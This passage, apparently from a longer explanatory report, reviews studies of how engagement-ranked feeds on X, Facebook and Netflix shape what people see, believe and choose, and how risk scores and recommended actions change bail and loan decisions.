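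Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did both on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed an extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not choose their outcomes after seeing the results.

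The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
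| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If ratings of anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet at about the 68th percentile of the chronological feed. The differences in partisanship and hostility are about half as large. Participants' own politics could have affected their ratings, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, and its ratings showed a similar pattern.

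Readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the ranked feed, and anger increased the most. The ranked feed seems to have provoked stronger feelings in general. The researchers had hypothesized that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their systems for whether users come back.

The last two rows are the most relevant to whether the ranking served users' stated values. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so the study does not support the common complaint that people would rather not have a ranked feed. But they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So, at least for political tweets, judging the feed by time spent could lead a designer to the opposite conclusion from judging it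 by what users said they wanted.

These differences probably understate the total influence of ranking. People often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, and authors learn to write what ranks well, so the chronological feed already contains some of the system's influence. But the differences could also overstate that influence. Participants rated every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past many of them. The sample was younger than Twitter's US users as a whole and more Democratic (56% against 43%). And a reader who feels worse about the other party right after a tweet may not feel that way a week later, so longer experiments are needed to test whether the effect lasts.

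### What a feed of wanted tweets would contain

If engagement is a poor proxy for what users want, a designer could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this using participants' answers about whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they had rated. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then built each person a new feed from their ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

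The feed ranked by readers' stated preferences contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards political out-groups than the engagement-based feed, and it left readers happier. On these measures, stated preferences look like a better ranking target than engagement.

But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. It became less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference could therefore create an echo chamber, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold. The feed also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement-based one.

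It is unclear how serious this drawback would be on a real platform. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement-based ranking had picked half of them. That pool may have contained few civil posts from the other party. A platform has millions of posts and might find some that users would welcome.

The researchers also tried a small change to the rule. Many tweets had the same score, so they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to an out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side. Someone still has to justify the researchers' preference for civility, but it overrode nobody's stated wishes because it decided only between tweets that a user had rated equally.

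The result may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion mostly by reflex and would not endorse doing so if asked, but favour their own party even on reflection. If so, asking people what they want would correct some of their biases and reinforce others.

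### Values people state and posts they reply to

Milli and colleagues asked participants about individual tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked more broadly whether the ranked feed favours posts that express its users' values. The two studies could have reached different results, because a user who cares about protecting nature might still want few posts about it.

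The researchers recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, matching the sample to quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. Participants reported their values in an inventory based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes 19 basic human values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed and their feed of followed accounts. The researchers then labelled the values each post expressed and compared users' stated values, the values in the posts, and which posts the ranking amplified.

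Some press accounts describe the measurement differently from the paper. The paper refers to "explicitly self-stated values", while Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, written in the researchers' own voice, refers to values that users had expressed in their posts. Posting is itself behaviour on the platform, so if the researchers had inferred values from posts, they would have compared one revealed preference with another.

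Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect users' stated values. But users' values correlated negatively with the values that the ranking amplified, according to the paper, as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). On average, then, the ranking was more likely to promote a post that clashed with a user's values than one that matched them. The correlation was negative for supporters of both parties, and the researchers reported that the misalignment was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

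A user could find her feed largely agreeable and still see more disagreeable posts than she would in a chronological one. The negative correlation describes which posts gain from ranking, and many of the posts in her feed come from accounts she follows, which were mostly aligned with her values.

The ranking was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable, protecting nature and concern for people far away. This may explain the gap between the parties. If Republicans care more about tradition and security, a system that promoted those values equally to everyone would suit them better, even if it had learned nothing about either party's habits.

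### Rare replies with large weights

Epstein and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how people reply. They found that users mostly do not follow accounts that clash with their values, and tend to like and repost things that fit their values. But people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, although replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. The ranked feed resembled the posts that people replied to more than the posts that they liked.

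Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary of research the institute helped fund, says that users engage more with content they disagree with. The researchers themselves report this pattern for replies but not for engagement as a whole. If only replies show this pattern, a designer need not distrust every engagement signal and could begin by giving replies less weight, or by distinguishing friendly replies from hostile ones.

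The scoring formula shows how replies could strongly affect a feed despite being a small share of interactions. Suppose that all the other interactions were likes, and that the model predicted each action as often as it occurred. If a reply had ten times the weight of a like, as in August 2026, replies would contribute about 42% of the total score. At the 2023 ratio of 54, they would contribute about 80%. The real mixture included reposts and other actions, and the weights in force in autumn 2024 are not public. But the arithmetic makes it plausible that users who mostly liked agreeable posts could still get a feed shaped by replies.

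The researchers suggest that the feedback was stronger for Democrats because they objected more to the posts they replied to. The system would then have learned from those objections and shown them more posts like those. Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know the underlying reason. There may have been more right-wing content on X for Democrats to object to, or the two parties' supporters may react differently to content they dislike.

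The study cannot establish that the weight on replies caused the misalignment, because the researchers observed the feed without changing the weight. Something else may lead to both replies and promotion. For example, a post about a political scandal may attract replies but be promoted because it is new or has many views. The timing may also matter, since the data come from the last weeks before a presidential election, when there was probably more political content than usual and more to argue about.

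Even so, the two audits' findings are fairly consistent. Milli and colleagues found that people did not want the political tweets that the ranking chose, and that those tweets were unusually angry. Epstein and colleagues offer a reason a system might choose them anyway. But both studies compared ranked feeds with posts from followed accounts, so they share that baseline's weaknesses and are not entirely independent tests.

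### X's reply, and the feed today

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026. He acknowledged that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts meant to provoke anger, and that angry replies had led the system to show people more of it. But he said the claim that the feed favours replies "is no longer true". He said X had given the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" the month before, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

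The published code supports part of this. JOPR found that X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one rather than a reply or repost. This raises the weight to 20, which is four times the usual weight, not fifteen times. Other replies keep a weight of 5, still ten times that of a like. X was therefore still rewarding predicted replies, and had started to reward some of them more.

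That could still reduce ragebait, because posts compete for places in the feed. Suppose that post A in the earlier example comes from a friend and post B from a stranger. Under the ordinary August weights, A scores 0.075. B scores 0.115, which the discount for strangers reduces to 0.086, so B ranks first. The bonus for friends raises A to 0.15, which puts it ahead of B even though B's score has not changed. Users with few friends on X, or whose friends seldom post, would benefit much less. The bonus would also raise posts from friends who like to provoke arguments.

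Bier's claim about the size of the reduction is harder to assess because, in his post as 404 Media quotes it, he does not define ragebait or explain how X measured it. Less ragebait also would not necessarily align the feed with users' values, since a post can conflict with someone's values without being written to anger anyone.

X has since gone further, if Mick's reading of the code is right. In November, it added labels for posts that appear to fish for replies. According to X's description, the ranking does not count predicted replies to labeled posts. This would address the problem more directly than the bonus for friends, because posts that fish for replies would no longer rank higher for the replies they are predicted to get. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because the last switch that controls it is not in the public code.

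Epstein and colleagues' findings describe the feed of autumn 2024. Since then, X has changed its weights several times and moved to a new ranking model, which Musk says has made the feed "purely AI" driven since November 2025. The misalignment may have shrunk, disappeared or grown, since a model that predicts replies more accurately could also be better at finding posts that people will object to. The code cannot show which happened, because it contains no record of what users value. To find out, researchers would have to collect both feeds and ask people about their values again. Establishing that the reply weight was responsible would also require varying it at random between users, which only X can do.

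## How feeds change opinions and choices

A ranked feed can show people angrier posts without changing their opinions. The audits of X compared the contents of two feeds to measure how ranking changes the posts people see. They could not measure ranking's effect on opinions, because nobody knows what the same users would have thought after weeks of reading the other feed.

If people who use different feeds hold different opinions, that doesn't show that the feeds caused the difference. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older on average, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. If their politics also differed, the feed might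 not be the cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random, so that apart from the feed, the groups differ only by chance.

### Switching X's feed on and off

Between July and September 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and surveyed them before and after. They ran the study without X's cooperation.

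The researchers also asked which feed people already used, so they could run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those who moved to the ranked feed with those who stayed gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, some of whom moved to the chronological one, gives the effect of switching it off. The table shows both effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on.

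| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |

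Only the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and several of their intervals nearly reach zero, so their size is quite uncertain. Testing many survey questions will also produce a few differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move the average user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

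The ranked feed did not make people more Republican or more hostile to the other side. The researchers combined party identification with *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the opposing one. This measure changed by −0.004 standard deviations, and the reported P value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, while views on a current news story change more easily. The shift in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats barely changing, but the sample was too small to test that difference reliably.

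If switching off the ranked feed had an effect that the researchers missed, it was probably too small to undo the effect of switching it on. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations when people left the ranked feed, and the P value implies a confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been about −0.12, which is outside that interval.

### The accounts people keep

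Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed gave more space to conservative posts and political activists, and much less to news organisations, than the chronological feed did. Some people who were new to the ranked feed then followed the activists it had shown them. Among the 2,387 participants whose follow lists the researchers could collect, switching the algorithm on increased follows of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32) but did not significantly affect follows of liberal accounts.

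These new follows also changed the chronological feed. The researchers' browser extension recorded both feeds, whichever one a participant was using. After seven weeks, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60%, higher for people newly assigned to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. No such difference existed before the experiment. Someone who went back to the chronological feed would therefore still see posts from accounts she had found through the ranked feed. Long-standing users of the ranked feed had presumably followed such accounts years earlier, and they kept following them when the researchers switched the ranking off.

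The change in people's chronological feeds is also experimental evidence that ranking influences the baseline in the audits of X.

The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so the evidence that the feed changes whom people follow is fairly strong. There is weaker evidence that these new follows are why opinions persist, because the researchers never moved the newly exposed group back to the chronological feed to see whether their new opinions lasted. They instead compared two different groups, and people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for personality. New follows probably don't explain the whole shift in opinion either, since the share of people who followed any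 conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, a smaller change than the one in views of Zelensky.

The direction of the shift doesn't show that X's designers wanted it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), reads it as a by-product of ranking by engagement, since the most engaging political posts in that time and place were conservative. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, well before Elon Musk bought the platform. But they think the effects also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and their experiment can't separate this explanation from Quattrociocchi's.

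### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier and better-known experiment, conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less incivility. Yet over three months the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

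How much this rules out depends on the precision of the estimates. Cunningham (2023) reviewed this experiment and two companion experiments on Facebook, and puts the 95% confidence intervals for affective polarisation at about ±0.03 standard deviations. One companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Neither had a detectable effect on polarisation, though people who saw no reshared posts learned less of the news.

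An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is small compared with the increase in American affective polarisation over 40 years, which Cunningham puts at 1.1 standard deviations. But he points out that the experiments changed each participant's feed and not those of their friends and family. Participants answered the survey after only about six weeks on average, and Facebook had already reduced the amount of partisan content it circulated. His rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. Milli and colleagues add that an experiment on individual readers can't measure any effect of ranking on what people write.

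None of this is evidence that the total effect is large. Cunningham himself doubts that social media caused most of the increase in polarisation, partly because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 grew fastest among the people least likely to be online.

Facebook also changed its algorithm during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that emergency measures against claims of voter fraud after the election reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. For part of the study, the researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with a ranked one that contained less misinformation than usual. This mainly affects the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content. The effect on attitudes is less clear.

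In Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, gives other reasons for the null result. Political attitudes change slowly, and people who find a feed dull may turn to equally polarising material on cable television or other websites. He and his colleagues also noted that increasing people's exposure to some kinds of content might have a stronger effect than reducing it.

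### Moving only the hostile posts

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the position of only one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 X users in the United States, all Democrats or Republicans with at least some politics in their feeds. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered the "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen.

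A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted posts with at least four of these features as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven days, it either pushed these posts far down the feed or added extra ones that matched the participant's politics. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

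Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth in the survey afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth in surveys within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% cut. The intervals are wide, so the true effects may differ more than the estimates do. But the effects go in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused them. And 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so probably few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

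Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of the long-term growth in American affective polarisation. The comparison makes two degrees sound rather large, and it doesn't mean that the change would last for years. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended. Anger and sadness had moved by about four or five points out of 100 while people were reading, but showed no significant difference by then.

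The researchers also found no significant change in engagement when people saw fewer hostile posts. People liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96%, and reshared 0.46% instead of 0.74%, but differences of this size could easily be chance in a sample of 727. The result suggests that a platform could demote hostile posts with little loss of engagement, though a platform that depends on engagement would want a larger trial before concluding that there was no loss.

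### Whether the experiments conflict

| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | X, 2023 | X, 2024 |
| Change | Ranked feed to chronological | Both directions | Hostile posts moved within the ranked feed |
| Time before final survey | About six weeks on average | About seven weeks | About a week |
| Views on policy and news | No detectable change | More conservative after switching on | Not among the outcomes |
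| Feelings about the parties | No detectable change | No detectable change | About two degrees warmer or colder |

The X experiment of 2023 did not overturn the Meta one, though newspaper readers might understandably think it did. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed, and when Gauthier and colleagues tested the same thing on X, they also found no effect. Nobody has run the opposite experiment on Facebook, which would move people who had never used its ranked feed onto it, and it would now be hard to find enough such people.

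The results for feelings about the parties are harder to reconcile. Cunningham cites an index of American polarisation that rose by about 25 points, or 1.08 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 23 points. On that scale, the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues measured would be about 0.09 standard deviations. The conversion is rough, but an effect of that size would have been well outside the ±0.03 of the Meta experiments, so they had enough participants to detect it.

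The difference in treatment is probably the best explanation for the different results. Moving people to a chronological Facebook feed showed them less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy sources, and these changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts they thought most likely to polarise. Changing the whole feed on X did not affect feelings about the parties either, so the results probably don't differ just because X polarises people more than Facebook. But Piccardi and colleagues also chose people with political feeds and questioned them almost immediately. Either choice could have enlarged the effect, and measuring by how much would require an experiment that tried both treatments on the same users at the same time.

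The dates also limit conclusions about today's feeds. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the Instagram test took place before the platform shifted to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021 to compete with TikTok. X has since replaced its ranking model too.

### What recommendations add to viewing

Recommendations on a streaming service most directly affect what people watch. Measuring this effect poses a similar problem, because Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers and would have watched some of them anyway.

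In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate viewers' tastes from the effect of recommendations, using a model of two million US Netflix users and about 7,000 titles. In the model, a title's appeal to a viewer is her taste for it plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Her taste is inferred from everything she has watched before. To estimate the bonus, the researchers assume that when two viewers have the same data in the recommender but are shown different titles, the difference is more or less due to chance. They tested the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed people more or less of certain categories. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually did.

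The researchers then simulated replacing the recommender with simpler ones. They estimated that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everybody, and by 4% if it went back to the type of algorithm it used ten years earlier. These figures compare one recommender with another, so they don't show what would happen if Netflix recommended nothing.

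The model also helps explain why people watch what the system recommends. The researchers compared how likely a viewer is to watch a title recommended to her with how likely an average viewer is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the gap exists because the system picks people who already like that sort of title. Another 42% exists because recommendations work better on the people the system picks, and only 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on any viewer. So Netflix viewers do not seem to simply watch whatever they are shown. However, these results come from simulations, and most of the researchers worked for Netflix and owned a stake in it.

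### Why more viewing may not mean more benefit

Suppose Netflix recommends a documentary to two people, and both watch it. One had never heard of it and is glad she found it. The other had meant to go to bed, and in the morning she regrets staying up. The model gives the recommendation the same credit for both, because each counts as one more viewing. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they watch, so watching an extra film doesn't show that it was worth any money to them.

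Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value of recommendations to users, because their model does not distinguish between telling someone something useful about a film and merely bringing it to her attention. They argue that engagement and variety are associated with satisfaction and with people keeping their subscriptions. This gives Netflix a reason to care about engagement and variety, though the link may be weaker for the viewing that recommendations add.

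Shopping experiments show that a recommendation can lead people to choose a plainly inferior product. In one experiment, 157 people each chose one of six portable chargers. Two of the chargers were identical to two others, except that they cost more or held less charge. When a supposed algorithm recommended the inferior versions, 49% of people chose one, compared with 9% of people who had no recommendation.

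Perhaps some participants took the higher price as a sign of quality, or hadn't looked closely at the alternatives. Another experiment, with headphones, kept the price constant and had some participants choose a pair before seeing a recommendation. After the system recommended an inferior pair, 38% changed their choice, compared with 14% after it recommended a good one. People who chose the inferior headphones also reported less confidence in their choice, so they may have deferred to the system because they were unsure.

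The samples were small, the choices mostly had no real consequences, and other research finds that people often reject good advice from algorithms. How much people defer to algorithms also seems to depend on what they know. In a test with medical treatments, 76% of people followed a system described as highly developed, and 50% followed one described as new. But the description made no significant difference to people who had first practised choosing among the treatments.

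A shop that counted only sales would have recorded the inferior chargers as a success for its recommender. To find out whether recommendations help customers, the shop would need to randomly vary which recommendations customers see and later ask them how satisfied they were with what they bought.

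## How a risk score changes what a decision-maker weighs

Unlike a shopper, who bears the consequences of following bad advice about a charger, a judge who sees a risk score is deciding about somebody else. She has to balance that person's liberty against public safety, and may have to answer for the result. The score can change her estimate of the risk, how much importance she gives risk compared with everything else, or the consequences she faces for departing from the advice. Advocates of risk scores usually promise only better estimates. If a score also changes what judges care about or fear, it changes the court's policy, probably without any public debate.

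### One bail decision

Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. She could err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by detaining someone who would have done neither. She considers the first error somewhat worse, so she rates its harm at 3 and the harm of the second at 2. She thinks this defendant has a 35% chance of missing court or committing a crime. The expected harm is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 if she releases him and 0.65 × 2 = 1.30 if she detains him, so she releases him. She would detain anyone whose risk she put above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%.

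Now suppose she sees a score that puts the risk at 50% and raises her own estimate to 45%. She detains him because her estimate has changed. If the score is accurate, this is the improvement its designers intended.

She might instead keep her estimate of 35% but give more weight to the risk, because the file now has a number for the chance of trouble and none for the job he would lose in jail. If she comes to give a bad release a weight of 4, her cut-off falls to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%, and she detains him.

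Finally, suppose the file also contains a recommendation to detain him. Her estimate and her view of the public interest stay the same, but she expects people to blame her if she releases him against advice and he commits a crime. If she gives that blame an extra weight of 1, her cut-off again falls to 33%, and she detains him.

An observer would see the same decision whether the risk score changed the decision-maker's estimate or her fear of blame. A more accurate score would help only if the problem was her estimate, and removing the recommended action would help only if the problem was her fear of blame.

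### Separating the estimate from its importance

Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't show whether the score changed people's estimates of risk or how much weight they gave those estimates. In one earlier experiment, 340 judges sentenced hypothetical defendants, and seeing a score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Either change could explain this result.

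Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They analysed results from 2,140 online workers in the United States. About half considered real defendants' profiles, and the rest considered applications for home improvement loans, which they were to treat as part of a government programme for people on low incomes. In each task, half the participants saw a score that predicted the chance of trouble before trial or of loan default, with no recommended action.

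The researchers needed to know how risky each person seemed to the participants who were deciding. Asking them would have drawn their attention to risk, which was the very effect under study. So a quarter of the participants only estimated risk, and the others only decided. For each defendant or applicant, the researchers used the average estimate, made with or without the score, as a stand-in for what the deciders believed. They then modelled how the odds of detention rose with estimated risk r, measured in tens of percentage points:

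without the score: log odds of detention = −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: log odds of detention = −3.88 + 0.87r

If the score had changed only the estimates, the two equations would be the same. The table shows what they imply, along with the equivalent results for loans.

| Estimated risk | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loan refusal, no score | Loan refusal, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
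| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the bail task, the score made decisions depend more on risk. Participants became more lenient towards defendants whose risk they estimated at below about 42%, and harsher towards those above that level. In the loan task, they became more likely to refuse applicants at every level of risk.

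### What the 1.9% and the 8.3% measure

In Green and Chen's simulations, the score increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points (the paper's abstract writes these as percentages). The researchers applied their models to thousands of other defendants and loan applicants, and compared the results with those for a hypothetical score that improved people's estimates but left their priorities unchanged.

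The change in how participants weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for White defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap in detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants who saw the score put the average risk at 40.7% for Black defendants and 35.7% for White defendants, so fewer Black defendants were probably in the range where the score made participants more lenient.

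The loan result is more troubling for advocates of risk scores. Participants who didn't see the score greatly overestimated the risk of default, and seeing it cut the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. If participants' priorities had stayed the same, these lower estimates would have reduced refusals from 22.2% to 14.9%. Instead, refusals rose by about one point to 23.2%, which is 8.3 points higher than if only the risk estimates had changed.

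This interpretation assumes that the deciders estimated risk the same way the predictors did. The predictors earned a bonus for accuracy, so they had more reason to attend to the score. Green and Chen reply that refusals rose for almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell, and that deciders who merely gave the score less attention would not have refused these applicants more often. But each applicant received only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without. If the score had no effect on refusals, chance alone would have raised them for about half of the applicants.

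Refusals tended to fall more where estimates fell more, so the deciders did not ignore the score. But they may have used it only to rank applicants, refusing roughly the riskiest fifth regardless of the actual level of risk. The bail result could also have arisen because the score made participants agree more about who was risky. Their decisions would then follow the average estimate more closely even if none of them gave risk more importance.

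Participants seemed unaware of any change. When they were asked afterwards to divide 100 points among the considerations that ought to matter, those who had seen the score gave about the same answers as those who had not. An organisation that checked for this effect by asking its staff what they value would probably miss it.

### How much laypeople can tell us about judges

The participants took about 19 minutes, knew only a few facts about each person, and faced no consequences for a bad decision. Judges and loan officers have training and professional duties, and often know things that are not in the data. Some judges also resist scores because they dislike the idea of software replacing or monitoring them.

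Green and Chen acknowledge this, but cite research in which the framing of a question influenced judges and financial professionals much as it did laypeople. They recommend using experiments like theirs as a cheap first test before experiments with professionals and studies of real decisions, which seems reasonable. Their experiment is decent evidence that a score can change how people weigh risk, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect in a courtroom. It also could not detect any fear of being blamed for departing from advice, because participants received no advice and faced no blame.

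### Kentucky adds a recommended action

Kentucky provides evidence from real judges. In early 2011, a court officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, described the case, and gave a risk level. The officer based the level on the total score from a 12-question checklist, where 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate, and 14 to 24 was high. The judge heard only the level, not the score, and set bail within a few minutes.

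In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist used to predict risk stayed the same, so Albright could study the effect of the new advice separately from any change in prediction.

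Her main design compares how decisions changed for defendants covered by the advice with how they changed for high-risk defendants. If judges had become more lenient that summer for some unrelated reason, they should have become more lenient in high-risk cases too, but decisions in those cases barely changed. In the cases covered by the advice, the rate of lenient decisions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points across the range of scores and by 15 points overall, an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%.

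The other design uses only defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 13.7 percentage points more likely to receive a lenient decision than those just above it. Some of this gap was due to the labels "moderate" and "high", and some to the defendants themselves, since those just above were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 points, so subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 points as the effect of the advice. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient decisions, this is also an increase of nearly 50%.

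The same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may not have done before. Albright tested this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same for both levels. Being labelled low rather than moderate raised leniency by 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 81% of cases. Adjusting for the other 19% reduces the estimate at the higher cut-off from 7.6 to 6.2 points. This correction is rough, because she had only about three months of data from before the law.

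A simpler check supports her conclusion. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points on the checklist, lenient decisions rose from 66% to about 81%. Judges can't have learned much from the label "low risk" when the person had no criminal record and a minor charge.

### Reputational cover

Albright argues that the new law changed judges' decisions by giving them reputational cover. The advice gave them no new information, because it followed directly from a risk level they already had. But a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect public anger, and if she followed the state's recommendation, she can shift some of the blame to the legislature. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they could lose their jobs if voters blame them.

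Some anecdotal evidence supports this. During bail reform in New York, judges often announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed six people. This was partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

But the study did not measure blame or judges' fear of it, and other explanations could also fit the data. The advice came from a statute, so some judges may have given liberty more importance because they thought elected lawmakers were entitled to ask for it. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. The study is strong evidence that a recommended action has an effect of its own, but weaker evidence about why. The same advice from a software vendor might have had less influence.

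### Why Black defendants gained less

The recommendation was the same for everyone with the same score, but Albright estimates that it raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated Black and White defendants with the same score fairly similarly. Afterward, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than White defendants to receive a lenient decision. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

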